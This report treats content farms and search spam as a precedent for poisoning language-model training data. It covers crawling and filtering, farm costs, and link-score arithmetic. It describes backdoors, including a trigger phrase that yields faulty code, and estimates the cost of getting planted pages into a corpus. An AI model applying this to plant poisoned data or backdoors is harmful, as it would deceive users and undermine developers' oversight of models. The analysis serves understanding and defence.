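# Content farms and search-engine spam as a precedent for poisoning AI training data

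## Mass-published pages and the text that trains language models

A content farm is a website or network of websites that publishes large numbers of cheap pages to earn money from visits. The trade grew up around search engines because pages that rank high for common questions attract readers, who bring in advertising income. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text gathered from the web by crawlers, which are automated programs that follow links and copy pages. Crawlers copy content-farm pages too. A person who wanted to plant text in a model's training data would have to do much of what content farms have done for over twenty years, which is to publish in bulk at low cost, get crawlers to collect the pages, and get the pages past junk filters. There is a long record of the costs, failures and countermeasures involved.

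### Content farms, link farms and web spam

eHow, a site of how-to articles that launched in 1999, is a plain example of a content farm. It covers everyday subjects of every kind and pays freelance writers by the article. The business does not depend on deceiving anyone, and a reader with a modest question may well get a modest answer. Since 2022 some operators have used language models in place of the freelancers. A farm whose text comes mostly from such models, without disclosure or real editing, is an AI content farm.

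*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spam as any deliberate action meant to make a search engine treat a page as more relevant or important than it really is. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina searched for "Kaiser pharmacy" on a major search engine and found an unhelpful page from techdictionary.com in second place. The site repeated a few lines of definitions, probably copied from a real dictionary, across thousands of pages that each linked to dozens of others. *Web Spam Detection* (Najork, 2009) lists the common techniques: filling pages with popular search terms, creating links to raise a page's score, and cloaking, which means showing the crawler a different page from the one human visitors see. Cloaking matters for training data too, because it can give a crawler text that no human visitor sees.

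Link farms exploit the weight that search engines give to links. PageRank, the best-known link score, rates a page by the number and scores of the pages that link to it, so a spammer can raise a page's score by setting up many others just to link to it. Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a public archive of web pages, ran into a large link-spam cluster in October 2017. Its crawler fetched 56 million pages from the cluster, 1.5% of that crawl, across 70,000 domains, and found links to 320,000 domains, according to slides by one of its engineers (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*).

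Content farming and web spam overlap but are not the same. Google forbids "scaled content abuse", the generation of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, however the publisher produced the text. It therefore judges both an eHow article and a machine-written one by their purpose and value. The software that prepares training data evaluates the text it receives without testing for purpose, and a fluent page written for bad reasons can look much like one written for good reasons.

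### From a published page to a trained model

If a content farm publishes an article on getting red wine out of a carpet, the article's route into training data is easiest to follow through Common Crawl, because the organisation documents it.

The crawler first has to find the article's address. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion entries in August 2023, and adds to it from links in earlier crawls and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. Each monthly crawl covers a small part of the database, with preference given to domains that are few links away from the rest of the web. In the set-up that Nagel described, a list of 4 billion addresses yielded about 3 billion pages. The rest were lost to missing pages, network faults and robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages not to fetch. *Training Data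 for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report, notes that the New York Times and Facebook use this file to keep Common Crawl away from most or all of their pages. A content farm that depends on search traffic has less reason to block crawlers.

After crawling the wine article, Common Crawl stores the page's code in one file and the extracted text, including the site's menus and footers, in another. The archive of raw pages is append-only, so the article normally stays there even after the farm deletes it or a search engine drops it.

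A developer then turns crawled pages into a corpus, the collection of text on which a model trains. The steps that do this make up a filtering pipeline, and Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes the usual ones:

- A language filter keeps pages in the wanted language, most often English. The wine article passes.
- Simple rules discard pages that contain listed words, or keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark. The second rule cuts the menus and leaves the article's sentences.
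- A classifier, itself a small trained model, scores each page by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia. The developer sets the score a page must reach.
- Deduplication removes identical pages or passages, and sometimes close copies. If the farm ran the same article on thirty domains, most of the thirty go.

The classifier step involves some arbitrary choices. For Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the research group EleutherAI used as its reference collection the text of web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. It set the passing score to get the amount of text it needed, so whether the wine article got in depended partly on that amount. The survival rate of a given kind of page is the share of crawled pages of that kind that a pipeline keeps, and it differs from one corpus to the next because of choices like these.

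Developers usually mix the filtered pages with smaller sources they consider high-quality, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. In pre-training, the model learns from this mixture to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. The wine article contributes hundreds of these predictions among billions or trillions. The developer then fine-tunes the model. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts it towards the answers they prefer, which can mask behaviour learned in pre-training.

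### How large Common Crawl is, and who uses it

The September 2026 crawl held 2.17 billion pages, or 361.4 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. October's was almost the same size, at 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. About one page in three was therefore new, which leaves considerable room each month for freshly published text. The whole archive goes back to 2008 and exceeds 10 pebibytes, and Common Crawl has a staff of roughly 18 people, according to its *About* page. The archive is still a sample of the web, and Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that it is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist.

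Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 (64%) were trained on filtered Common Crawl data. The true number may be higher because the developers of some models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, published nothing about their training data. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens assembled for GPT-3, the model OpenAI used to build the first ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reported that a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as companies that train on the archive. Common Crawl called several of The Atlantic's claims false, chiefly that it had lied to publishers.

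Several of the largest companies also run their own crawlers, and outsiders cannot see how pages get from these crawlers into training data. Findings about mass-published pages in Common Crawl apply to those companies only as far as their crawling and filtering resemble the public methods.

### Poisoning, and the difference between training and retrieval

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. A supplement maker would be attempting it if it published ten thousand pages praising its pills in the hope that later models would recommend them. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger. For example, the poisoner might publish many documents in which one odd phrase always comes before faulty computer code. If the attack worked, the model would write faulty code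 when a request contained the phrase and sound code otherwise, so ordinary testing would probably miss the fault.

Poisoning works through a model's training data, but a chatbot can also repeat a bad page that it retrieved while answering a question. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and retrieval. GPTBot collects pages that may be used in training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question requires it. A site's owner can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

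Retrieved text can appear in an answer soon after publication, often with a link, and it drops out once the page goes offline or the search engine demotes it. Text learned in training takes months to have any effect, carries no link, and stays for as long as people use the model. Search engines' spam systems screen pages for retrieval, but training corpora are screened by a separate filtering pipeline, so a spam site that Google has demoted may still be in a crawl.

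Reports on spam and AI often fail to distinguish text that enters training data from pages that chatbots find through search. The phrase "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) has added to the confusion. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) classes grooming as a form of data poisoning, but it was replying to a widely cited report by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard that had used the idea for both. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, ties the phrase to a retrieval problem, the targeting of data voids, which are topics on which a search turns up few reliable pages.

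To compare these explanations, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked false claims to four chatbots with web search in April 2025. They asked each question four times from each of two cities, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites. Nearly all of those 34 answered questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the citations better than grooming did. The citations are good evidence of retrieval but weaker evidence about training, because a claim planted on an obscure subject would also surface mainly when somebody asked about that subject, and the researchers did not test the chatbots with search switched off.

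On 15 May 2026 Google amended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The earlier wording, which Search Engine Land printed beside the new one, mentioned only ranking. Neither version covers what goes into a training corpus.

### What a spammer wants and what a poisoner wants

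Spammers want their pages to rank high in search results because rank brings visits and money, and they can check whether they have succeeded. Anyone can search for the target phrase to see where a page ranks, and the spammer's advertising account shows the visits and revenue. Google forbids automated queries that check rankings, which suggests that the practice is common. It also tells site owners about some of the penalties its reviewers impose, and why. A spammer whose pages drop in the rankings can use this feedback to change something and try again.

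A poisoner wants to change a model that does not exist yet, and mostly cannot see what happens to the planted pages after the crawl. Common Crawl publishes an index in which anybody can look up whether a crawl captured a given address, and outsiders can examine a few finished corpora. However, Baack found that leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pre-training data and cite competition as the reason. Once a model is released, the poisoner can test it, and a rare trigger phrase might clearly show that the poisoning worked. If the test shows no effect, the poisoner cannot tell whether the crawler missed the pages, the classifier or deduplication removed them, there were too few to matter, or fine-tuning hid the effect.

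In other respects, the poisoner's task is easier. The pages don't need readers or a place in the first ten search results, and they can still serve their purpose if a search engine removes them after the crawler has copied them. But they earn no money unless the poisoner also runs them as a content farm.

The two are becoming harder to tell apart in ordinary marketing. Practitioners of search-engine optimisation (SEO), who use honest or deceptive means to make pages rank higher, have begun to take an interest in training data, with Common Crawl's encouragement. A 2025 post on Common Crawl's blog told businesses that presence in AI training data was becoming as vital as search rankings had been, and in 2026 the organisation issued a free guide to help SEO practitioners stay visible in its crawl. A company that follows this advice with accurate pages is hardly an attacker, but it does place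 text where models will learn from it, in the hope that they will mention the company more often.

### What the precedent can measure

Four things about bulk publishing bear directly on poisoning: what a page costs, how long it lasts before somebody detects it, how likely a crawler is to fetch it, and how likely a filtering pipeline is to keep it. The last two multiply to give the inclusion probability, the chance that a published page ends up in a finished corpus:

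inclusion probability = chance of being crawled × survival rate

In an example with invented figures, a crawler fetches one page in ten and a pipeline keeps one in five of those, so each published page has a 2% chance of entering the corpus. Publishing 10,000 pages would then put about 200 in the corpus, and at one dollar a page, each planted document would cost 50 dollars. Their effect would depend on how many documents it takes to change a model, which spammers never had a reason to find out.

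The sooner a spam page is detected and removed, the fewer crawls can collect it. Common Crawl gathered its August 2026 pages between the 7th and the 20th of the month, so that crawl could not have collected a page that was online only in the last week of August. A page that lasts a year has about twelve chances to be collected, but those chances are not independent. About two thirds of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl had appeared in an earlier one, partly because the crawler repeatedly prioritises the same well-linked domains. A domain with a poor link score may be left out of all twelve crawls for the same reason.

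The survival rate needs the most care when applied to data poisoning, because rates measured on ordinary content-farm pages may be too low for text written to pass training filters. Content farms write for search rankings and advertising, and have had little reason to try to pass those filters. A poisoner would have a strong reason to try, and could test drafts against published filtering methods before putting them online.

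## What content farms cost and how they earn

The operator of a content farm first finds out what people search for and which of those searches advertisers will pay to appear beside. Writers or a language model then produce a page on each topic. Readers arrive through a search engine or through a feed such as Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users who have not searched for anything. Farms usually earn money from advertising on the page. Some also earn affiliate fees, which are commissions a shop pays when a reader follows a link and buys something, and some sell links to site owners who want to rise in search rankings.

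### Demand Media and the fifteen-dollar article

Around 2010 the best-known content farm belonged to Demand Media, the American company that owned eHow. According to *Large-Scale Content-Creation Sites* (2010), a blog post by an employee of the question-and-answer company Answers.com, Demand Media's software sorted through search logs and advertisers' bids to find subjects that would attract both readers and advertisers. The subjects also had to last, because an article on how to hang a door can earn money for years, unlike most news stories. Richard Rosenblatt, the chief executive, found that topics chosen by software could bring in 4.9 times as much revenue as those chosen by editors, according to MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010).

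The company listed each topic in a database, where freelance writers signed up for it. An automated plagiarism checker and a human copy editor checked the finished article before it appeared on eHow or a sister site. The company usually paid $15 to $20 an article and about $30 a video, according to the press column *Plentiful Content, So Cheap* (2011). A Wired passage quoted in Rosen's (2009) interview with Rosenblatt reported that most media companies were trying to make online content valuable enough to cover its cost. Rosenblatt thought they had this backwards, and kept rates low to fit the cost of an article to what it could earn.

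In 2009 about 10,000 freelancers were producing roughly 4,000 articles and videos a day for Demand Media. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that the company expected $200 million in revenue that year and would pay its producers $17 million. Part of the revenue came from domain names, so the articles were less profitable than those figures suggest. By January 2011, 13,000 freelancers were producing more than 5,000 items a day, according to RealClearMarkets' *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (2011). At $15 each, 5,000 items cost $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year. Press estimates of the company's value ranged from $1 billion to $2 billion.

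The company had more than 2 million pieces online by the time Columbia Journalism Review ran a first-hand account by one of the company's writers, and nearly 59 million people visited in a single month. That is about 30 visitors a month for each piece, so a typical article had to stay online for a long time to earn back what the company paid its writer. It also needed Google to keep sending readers, and in 2011 Google changed its rankings to push content farms down.

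### What language models changed

Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ, ran content farms both before and after language models could write usable articles. WIRED's Kate Knibbs, who profiled him in 2024, said in On the Media's *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business* that ChatGPT cut the time to write twelve blog posts from four hours to 40 seconds. Vujinović said that he owned more than 2,000 sites, of which Knibbs could confirm a few dozen, and that his staff still checked the articles' facts. He recalled that more than ten people worked every day at The Frisky, a former women's magazine site he had bought, before the switch to ChatGPT.

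The costs became clearer when the operator of more than 200 sites left its instructions to the language model readable in its pages' code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), who work for DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, described the network in *DV Exclusive* and named it AutoBait. It publishes slideshows on subjects such as worrying moles. The operator supplies a title, a summary length and a number of slides. For each slide the model writes a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words, and the most shocking slides come first. Many of the sites use domains whose previous owners had let the registration lapse, and one had belonged to a financial blogger who died, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

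Nagornov and colleagues put AutoBait's costs at 4 cents a slide. Its longest articles have 56 slides, which at that rate come to $2.24, hence the figure of "less than $2.25" a page that Axios repeated. But the 4 cents is the cost of running an image-generating model, so the estimate seems to include nothing for the text, although a page of that length contains roughly 2,800 to 3,900 words. A poisoner of language models would want only text on the web, and could avoid nearly all of the documented cost by leaving out the pictures.

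Setting up a site is cheap too. According to 404 Media, Jack Brewster reported in the Wall Street Journal that he paid $105 for a partisan news site about Ohio politics. It criticised the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown and favoured his Republican opponent. The site could serve a political purpose without earning the money back.

Some operators spend much more and buy whole publications. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated one such company, Brown Brothers Media, for the technology site Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. The company bought established sites covering space travel, parenting or business news, and published many thousands of AI-generated articles on them each month. Former insiders told Futurism that the company fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

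### How many AI content farms there are

NewsGuard began counting AI-run news sites in the spring of 2023. Its analysts found the first 49 by typing phrases common in chatbot output into search engines, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Rise of AI-Generated News Websites*. All 49 had published at least one article containing a chatbot's error message, such as "as an AI language model", Rappler reported. A site whose operator deleted such messages would probably not have been counted.

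By November 2024 the total had reached 1,121, according to *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024). In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced that it had identified 3,006 sites, more than double the number a year earlier, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), published in July 2026, gives a later, undated count of 3,749. The increase of 743 fits NewsGuard's stated pace if the count was taken in about May, but would mean slower growth if it was taken in July.

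To enter NewsGuard's tracker a site must meet four criteria, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set out:

- AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that nobody exercises significant human oversight before publication.
- An average reader could assume that human journalists wrote the site.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

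The March 2026 announcement drops the criterion on human oversight and lists the other three. It also describes a new method, in which software from Pangram Labs flags news and information sites with a substantial amount of AI-written text and NewsGuard's analysts review the flagged sites to remove false positives. Some of the growth since 2023 may therefore come from better detection.

The count leaves out part of the industry. Analysts review sites that the software has flagged, so they may never see a farm whose text the software mistakes for human writing. The tracker covers only news and information sites in 16 languages, so it leaves out recipe sites and collections of product reviews. It also excludes farms that disclose their use of AI, even if only in small print, regardless of the quality of their articles.

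Deepsee.io, a company that compiles block lists for advertisers, classed 221,194 domains as AI slop in 2026, up from 96,791 in May 2025, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. That is about sixty times NewsGuard's later count, but Deepsee.io's figure covers websites of every kind. Both companies sell their lists, so they benefit commercially if the problem is large and growing.

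Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, works more slowly and by hand. He distrusts automatic detectors because he thinks they wrongly flag too many sites and miss too many others. He checks whether a site's named journalists exist, how many articles each one publishes and at what hours, and which other sites share its owner or advertising account. His list grew from about 75 sites in May 2024 to 1,000 in February 2025 and to more than 15,000 in French alone by July 2026. NewsGuard's list, counting sites in every language, is only a quarter as long.

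Manach also found that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, launched more than three quarters of these sites. About 100 of these publishers run link farms of more than 20 news sites each, and some run more than 10,000. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how many people are involved. One person with modest means can probably keep thousands of sites online.

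### How automated advertising pays for them

Content farms rarely have to look for advertisers. An operator signs up with an advertising service such as Google AdSense and leaves space for ads on each page. When a reader opens the page, software offers the space to automated bidders and displays the winner's ad within a fraction of a second. The industry calls this programmatic advertising. The advertiser has usually specified a type of reader and a price, and may never learn which sites showed the ad. Sadeghi and colleagues say this system delivers ads without regard to the nature or quality of the website.

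NewsGuard has found as many as 141 well-known brands advertising on content farms within two months. In October 2025, an AI content farm called "News 24" published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Ads from Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and several other large companies ran on the story and helped fund it.

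The advertising trade calls a site that exists mainly to display ads "made for advertising". Many AI content farms fit this description, but the category is older than language models and includes sites with human writers. Made-for-advertising sites accounted for two thirds of the wasted automated ad spending in a June 2023 report by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, according to MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years*. Their median share of spending later fell to 0.8%, and ANA (2025) reported 0.39% for the third quarter of 2025.

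The figures suggesting that advertisers have nearly stopped paying for such sites come from companies that take part in ANA's benchmark, and these companies have changed where they buy. In the 2023 study, 59% of spending went through open marketplaces, where anyone can buy the space on offer and where made-for-advertising pages are more common, as the law firm Reed Smith explained in a commentary. Two years later, nearly 88% of participants' spending went through private marketplaces, which admit only selected buyers, according to ANA's second-quarter benchmark (2025). Deepsee.io's list more than doubled between May 2025 and 2026, which is hard to explain if the industry has lost its income. Careful advertisers have probably moved away, while less careful ones still pay.

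Even 0.39% of advertisers' spending would pay for many articles. For every $100 million spent, it comes to $390,000, which would have bought 26,000 articles at Demand Media's rate of $15 and would buy far more from a language model.

### What AI-run sites earn

Revenue is harder to establish than cost, because operators do not publish accounts and have reasons to exaggerate. Vujinović guessed that The Frisky might be earning $100,000 a year, but On the Media could not verify the figure. Part of his income comes from sponsored posts, which sex-toy companies in particular still buy. Knibbs reported that Vujinović was already losing traffic on The Frisky and other large sites as people noticed that they were machine-written.

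Some operators buy ads to attract readers, then earn more than they spent by showing those readers other ads, a practice known as arbitrage. An operator might pay 2 cents per click and earn 3 cents from each visitor. Digiday reported on networks that use pictures of AI-generated "girlfriends" to get people to click through to low-quality AI-written pages and paid search results. DoubleVerify estimated that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but could not estimate the total for all of them. It described the pages as full of ads from real brands, but Rocky Moss, the head of Deepsee.io, who tracks similar pages, had not seen brand ads there.

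The largest reported sums come from Google Discover. Manach told Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, that operators earn money by selling links that raise other sites' rankings and by getting articles into Discover to collect ad revenue. Those who tried for Discover hoped to earn thousands of dollars a day. Manach later told Jordaan that two publishers had made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site, though no public accounts confirm the sum. He also said that readers spent a long time on one deceptive article because they were picking it apart and writing complaints, and that Google's software counted this as interest and recommended the article more widely.

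Audience figures make earnings on that scale plausible for a few sites. GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) measured the readership of 232 French AI-generated news sites and found that nearly 40% of the French population visited them. Jordaan puts the number at 23 million people a month in April 2026, up from 15 or 16 million in December. The study picked the sites from the 1,000 that Discover recommended most or from those that Microsoft's news portal MSN recommended, so these are the industry's successful sites. Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. That may well be true, but operators publish thousands of articles a day, so the remainder would still be large.

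Brown Brothers Media claimed in 2025 that its sites drew more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily check. The company began deleting large amounts of content when Futurism's reporters asked about it. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being, less than two weeks after the reporters' investigation appeared. Publicity can evidently shut down a farm that depends on advertisers and Google, but it does not remove the farm's articles from Common Crawl's archive.

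### Breaking even, and publishing without revenue

How many readers a page needs depends on two numbers:

visits needed = cost per page ÷ revenue per visit

Suppose a farm earns $10 per thousand visits, or one cent a visit. This rate is only an illustration, but it can be compared with figures from the 2023 ANA study. According to ANA's summary, the study's participants spent $123 million on 35.5 billion ad displays, or about $3.46 per thousand. Transaction costs took 29% of the money, so sites would have received about $2.46 per thousand displays. At that rate, a farm would need to show each visitor about four ads to earn $10 per thousand visits. A low-quality site may get less for each ad, but it can also show more of them. AutoBait puts up to eight on every slide and replaces them every few seconds.

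| Kind of page | Cost per page | Visits needed at 1 cent each | Pages for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Media article | $15 | 1,500 | 667 |
| AutoBait slideshow with 56 pictures | $2.25 | 225 | 4,444 |
| Short generated text (illustrative cost) | $0.01 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

At Demand Media's average of about 30 visitors a month, a 15-dollar article would have earned back its cost in a little over four years, or sooner if each visitor read several articles. This explains why the company chose its topics carefully and avoided news. A one-cent page pays for itself with a single view, so its operator can afford to publish almost anything and wait to see what Google recommends. Manach has seen one supposed journalist publish 500 articles in a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the odds of a recommendation.

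Most pages in an operation like that will find few readers or none, but a crawler may still copy them. The fall in costs has therefore probably made more unread text available for training corpora than one would guess from the audience figures.

The one-cent figure leaves out domains, hosting and the operator's time. A set-up cost of $105, which is what Brewster's site cost, adds about one cent per page to a site with 10,000 pages, doubling the cost of each page. With only 100 pages, it adds more than a dollar per page. A publisher who wants cheap pages has to put many on each site, which also makes the site look more like a content farm.

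Someone who doesn't need revenue can publish as many pages as their budget covers, regardless of how many visits the pages get. At one cent a page, each planted document in the earlier example would cost 50 cents instead of 50 dollars. A company promoting a product could pay that out of a small marketing budget, and a state-backed network or a person with a grudge could also afford it.

A site without advertising also avoids some of the pressures on ordinary farms. Vujinović told On the Media that his sites publish nothing about politics, and Knibbs reported that his staff try to avoid anything offensive enough to drive advertisers away. Automated ad sales weaken that restraint, as the ads beside the Coca-Cola story show, but a site without ads has no advertisers to lose. Block lists would not affect it, because they work by cutting off a farm's income. An investigator like Manach would have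 no advertising account to trace across the owner's other sites, although shared domain records and invented authors could still expose it.

A poisoner does not need to run a site. Operators like Vujinović already sell sponsored posts, and a buyer could supply text meant for a language model as easily as text meant for shoppers. Publishers have begun to sell something similar openly. Manach told Jordaan that two of the largest in France offer brands a service intended to get chatbots to mention them. He did not say whether the service targets what chatbots look up or what they learn in training, and the customers may not care. They are paying for space on sites that search engines and crawlers already visit, an advantage that a new site full of one-cent pages would lack.

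## How link farms and borrowed sites gain standing

A new site full of one-cent pages starts at a disadvantage because nobody links to it. Search engines and crawlers have found far more addresses than they can process, so they use links to decide which sites to prioritize. Cui, Sparkman and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, estimated that 1,000 well-linked domains supplied about 18% of Google's index in 2008, or 5.5 billion of its 30 billion pages. Those domains were roughly 0.001% of the ones the researchers' crawler had found.

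Crawlers limit their visits to each site because some sites can generate endless pages. A server can produce a page for any address a visitor requests and fill it with links to more invented addresses. If each page has 1,000 such links, a crawler that follows them all has a billion addresses in its queue after three rounds. Early versions of IRLbot, the crawler that Cui and colleagues used, regularly got stuck in sites like this. The later version set a page limit for each domain based on how many other domains linked to it.

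Common Crawl also favours well-linked domains. It reported in January (Common Crawl, 2026) that SEO practitioners were studying its published link data to find out why chatbots recommend some domains so often.

### PageRank and the arithmetic of a simple farm

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, based PageRank on an imaginary reader who clicks at random. With probability d the reader follows one of the links on the current page. Otherwise the reader jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run:

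PageRank of page i = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum, over each page j that links to i, of PageRank of j ÷ number of links on j)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, and d, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The scores add up to 1, so the average page scores 1/N. A page with no incoming links still gets 0.15/N from the random jumps. A link farm passes these small amounts from many pages to one.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much a farm can collect. In their basic farm, each of k pages has a single link, which points to the target, and the target links back to all k. Links from outside the farm also bring the target a score of λ, counted here after damping. With t for the target's score and b for the score of each farm page, the PageRank formula gives two equations:

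b = (1 − d)/N + dt/k

t = λ + (1 − d)/N + dkb

Putting the first into the second gives

t = λ + d²t + (1 − d)(dk + 1)/N

and solving for t gives

t = λ/(1 − d²) + (dk + 1)/((1 + d)N)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina count λ before damping, so their formula has dλ in place of λ but is otherwise identical. At d = 0.85 the factor 1/(1 − d²) is 3.6, so outside links add 3.6 times as much to the target's score as they would without the farm. (If λ is counted before damping, its multiplier in the formula is 3.06.) If k is 10,000, the farm's own pages contribute about 4,600 times the average page's score.

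The table leaves out outside links and shows how much of the gain comes from the way the pages link to each other.

| Arrangement | Target's score (average page = 1) |
|---|---|
| No page links to the target | 0.15 |
| 10,000 farm pages link to the target | 1,275 |
| The target also links back to the farm pages | 4,595 |
| Two such farms, whose targets link only to each other | 8,501 each |

The link back helps because the imaginary reader who leaves the target lands on a farm page whose only link returns to the target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that a farm of a given size does best when its pages link only to the target, the target links only to them, and every link the farm can get from outside points to the target.

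Two owners can still gain by working together, as the last row shows. The researchers also modelled ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages. When all the targets linked to each other, all ten farms gained, and the smallest gained most. When the targets formed a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm scored lower than it would have alone. Its owner would have reason to leave or to charge the others for staying, and the researchers say that some alliances do involve payment.

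At one cent a page, a farm of 10,000 pages costs about $100 before hosting. But one good outside link can replace much of such a farm. Suppose a page with 10,000 times the average score has ten links, one of them to the target. By the formula above, that link raises the target's score as much as 6,667 farm pages would.

### Counting domains instead of pages

A search engine or crawler can make farms more expensive by scoring whole domains instead of individual pages. Putting 10,000 pages on one domain then helps no more than putting up a single page. Even at an illustrative $1 per domain, giving each of those pages its own domain would cost the owner $10,000.

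The score is for registered domains rather than host names, which matters because a domain's owner can create host names, longer names such as shop.example.com, for free. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017) describes a map of links among 5.1 billion host names, possibly half or more of which belonged to link-spam clusters. Nagel, Common Crawl's engineer, had traced 2.25 billion host names to 300,000 spam domains, an average of 7,500 each. The link-spam cluster in that October's crawl came from the same domains.

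Real link farms buy thousands of domains. Marginalia's *On Link Farms* (2021), a post by the operator of a small search engine, counted nearly 10,000 link-farm domains and said the list was probably incomplete. More than a quarter of them ended in .xyz, which the operator attributed to low prices and weak oversight. The post roughly sketched one operation as ten domains with 500 host names each and 10,000 known addresses on each host name, for a total of 50 million addresses.

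Even a score of 4,600 times the average is far below the scores of the best-known sites, because link scores are very unequal. Common Crawl's map for May to July 2026 has 118.0 million domains and 2.8 billion links between them. On a map of that size, a farm of 10,000 domains would give its target about 0.004% of all PageRank. *BUbiNG* (2016), a paper on a web crawler of that name, reports that google.com alone had about 1% in a worldwide crawl from 2015. A farm can lift an unknown site well above other unknown sites, but it would need to be hundreds of times larger to rival the best-known ones.

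### Harmonic centrality

Harmonic centrality scores a site by how few link steps separate other sites from it:

harmonic centrality of x = sum, over every other site y, of 1 ÷ (fewest link steps from y to x)

A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two steps away adds a half, and a site that can't reach x through any chain of links adds nothing. If two sites link to x, and three more sites link to those two, x scores 2 + 3/2 = 3.5.

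Link farms add little to a target's score under this formula. Ten thousand farm sites that link directly to a target add 10,000 points, and the target gains nothing by linking back. In the 2015 crawl, google.com scored 10.1 million and mozilla.org, in tenth place, scored 8.0 million.

In theory, harmonic centrality resists link farms well but gives little protection against borrowed links. A single link from mozilla.org would give its target at least half of mozilla.org's score, or about 4 million points, which is 400 times what the farm provides. This is because any site that can reach mozilla.org in n steps can reach the target in at most n + 1, and 1/(n + 1) is at least half of 1/n. Unlike PageRank, harmonic centrality does not divide a page's influence among its links, so the link would add as much if the page had a thousand others.

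*BUbiNG* compared the top ten sites by PageRank, harmonic centrality and number of incoming links in three crawls of about a billion pages each. In the rankings by host name, most of PageRank's top sites were spam or service sites, such as domain sellers, while harmonic centrality mostly picked out government bodies, broadcasters and large companies. The paper calls harmonic centrality "much more precise and less prone to spam" than the other two scores.

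But in the crawl of British sites, the host postcodeof.co.uk came first by all three measures. It had direct links from 726,240 host names, which supplied more than half of its harmonic centrality score of 1.32 million. When the researchers grouped host names by registered domain, it dropped out of all three top tens, and the BBC led on harmonic centrality. Some of the resistance credited to harmonic centrality may therefore come from counting domains rather than host names.

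Cui and colleagues ran a closer test, though of a different score. They ranked the domains in crawls from 2007 and 2009, then opened the top 1,000 on each list in a browser to look for spam. PageRank's top 1,000 included more than 30 spam domains in each crawl. Ranking by the number of domains exactly two links away left one in the first crawl and two in the second. That count ignores direct links, so a group of several hundred news domains that all linked to each other gained nothing from those links. Harmonic centrality counts direct links, and its spam total would probably fall between those of the other two scores.

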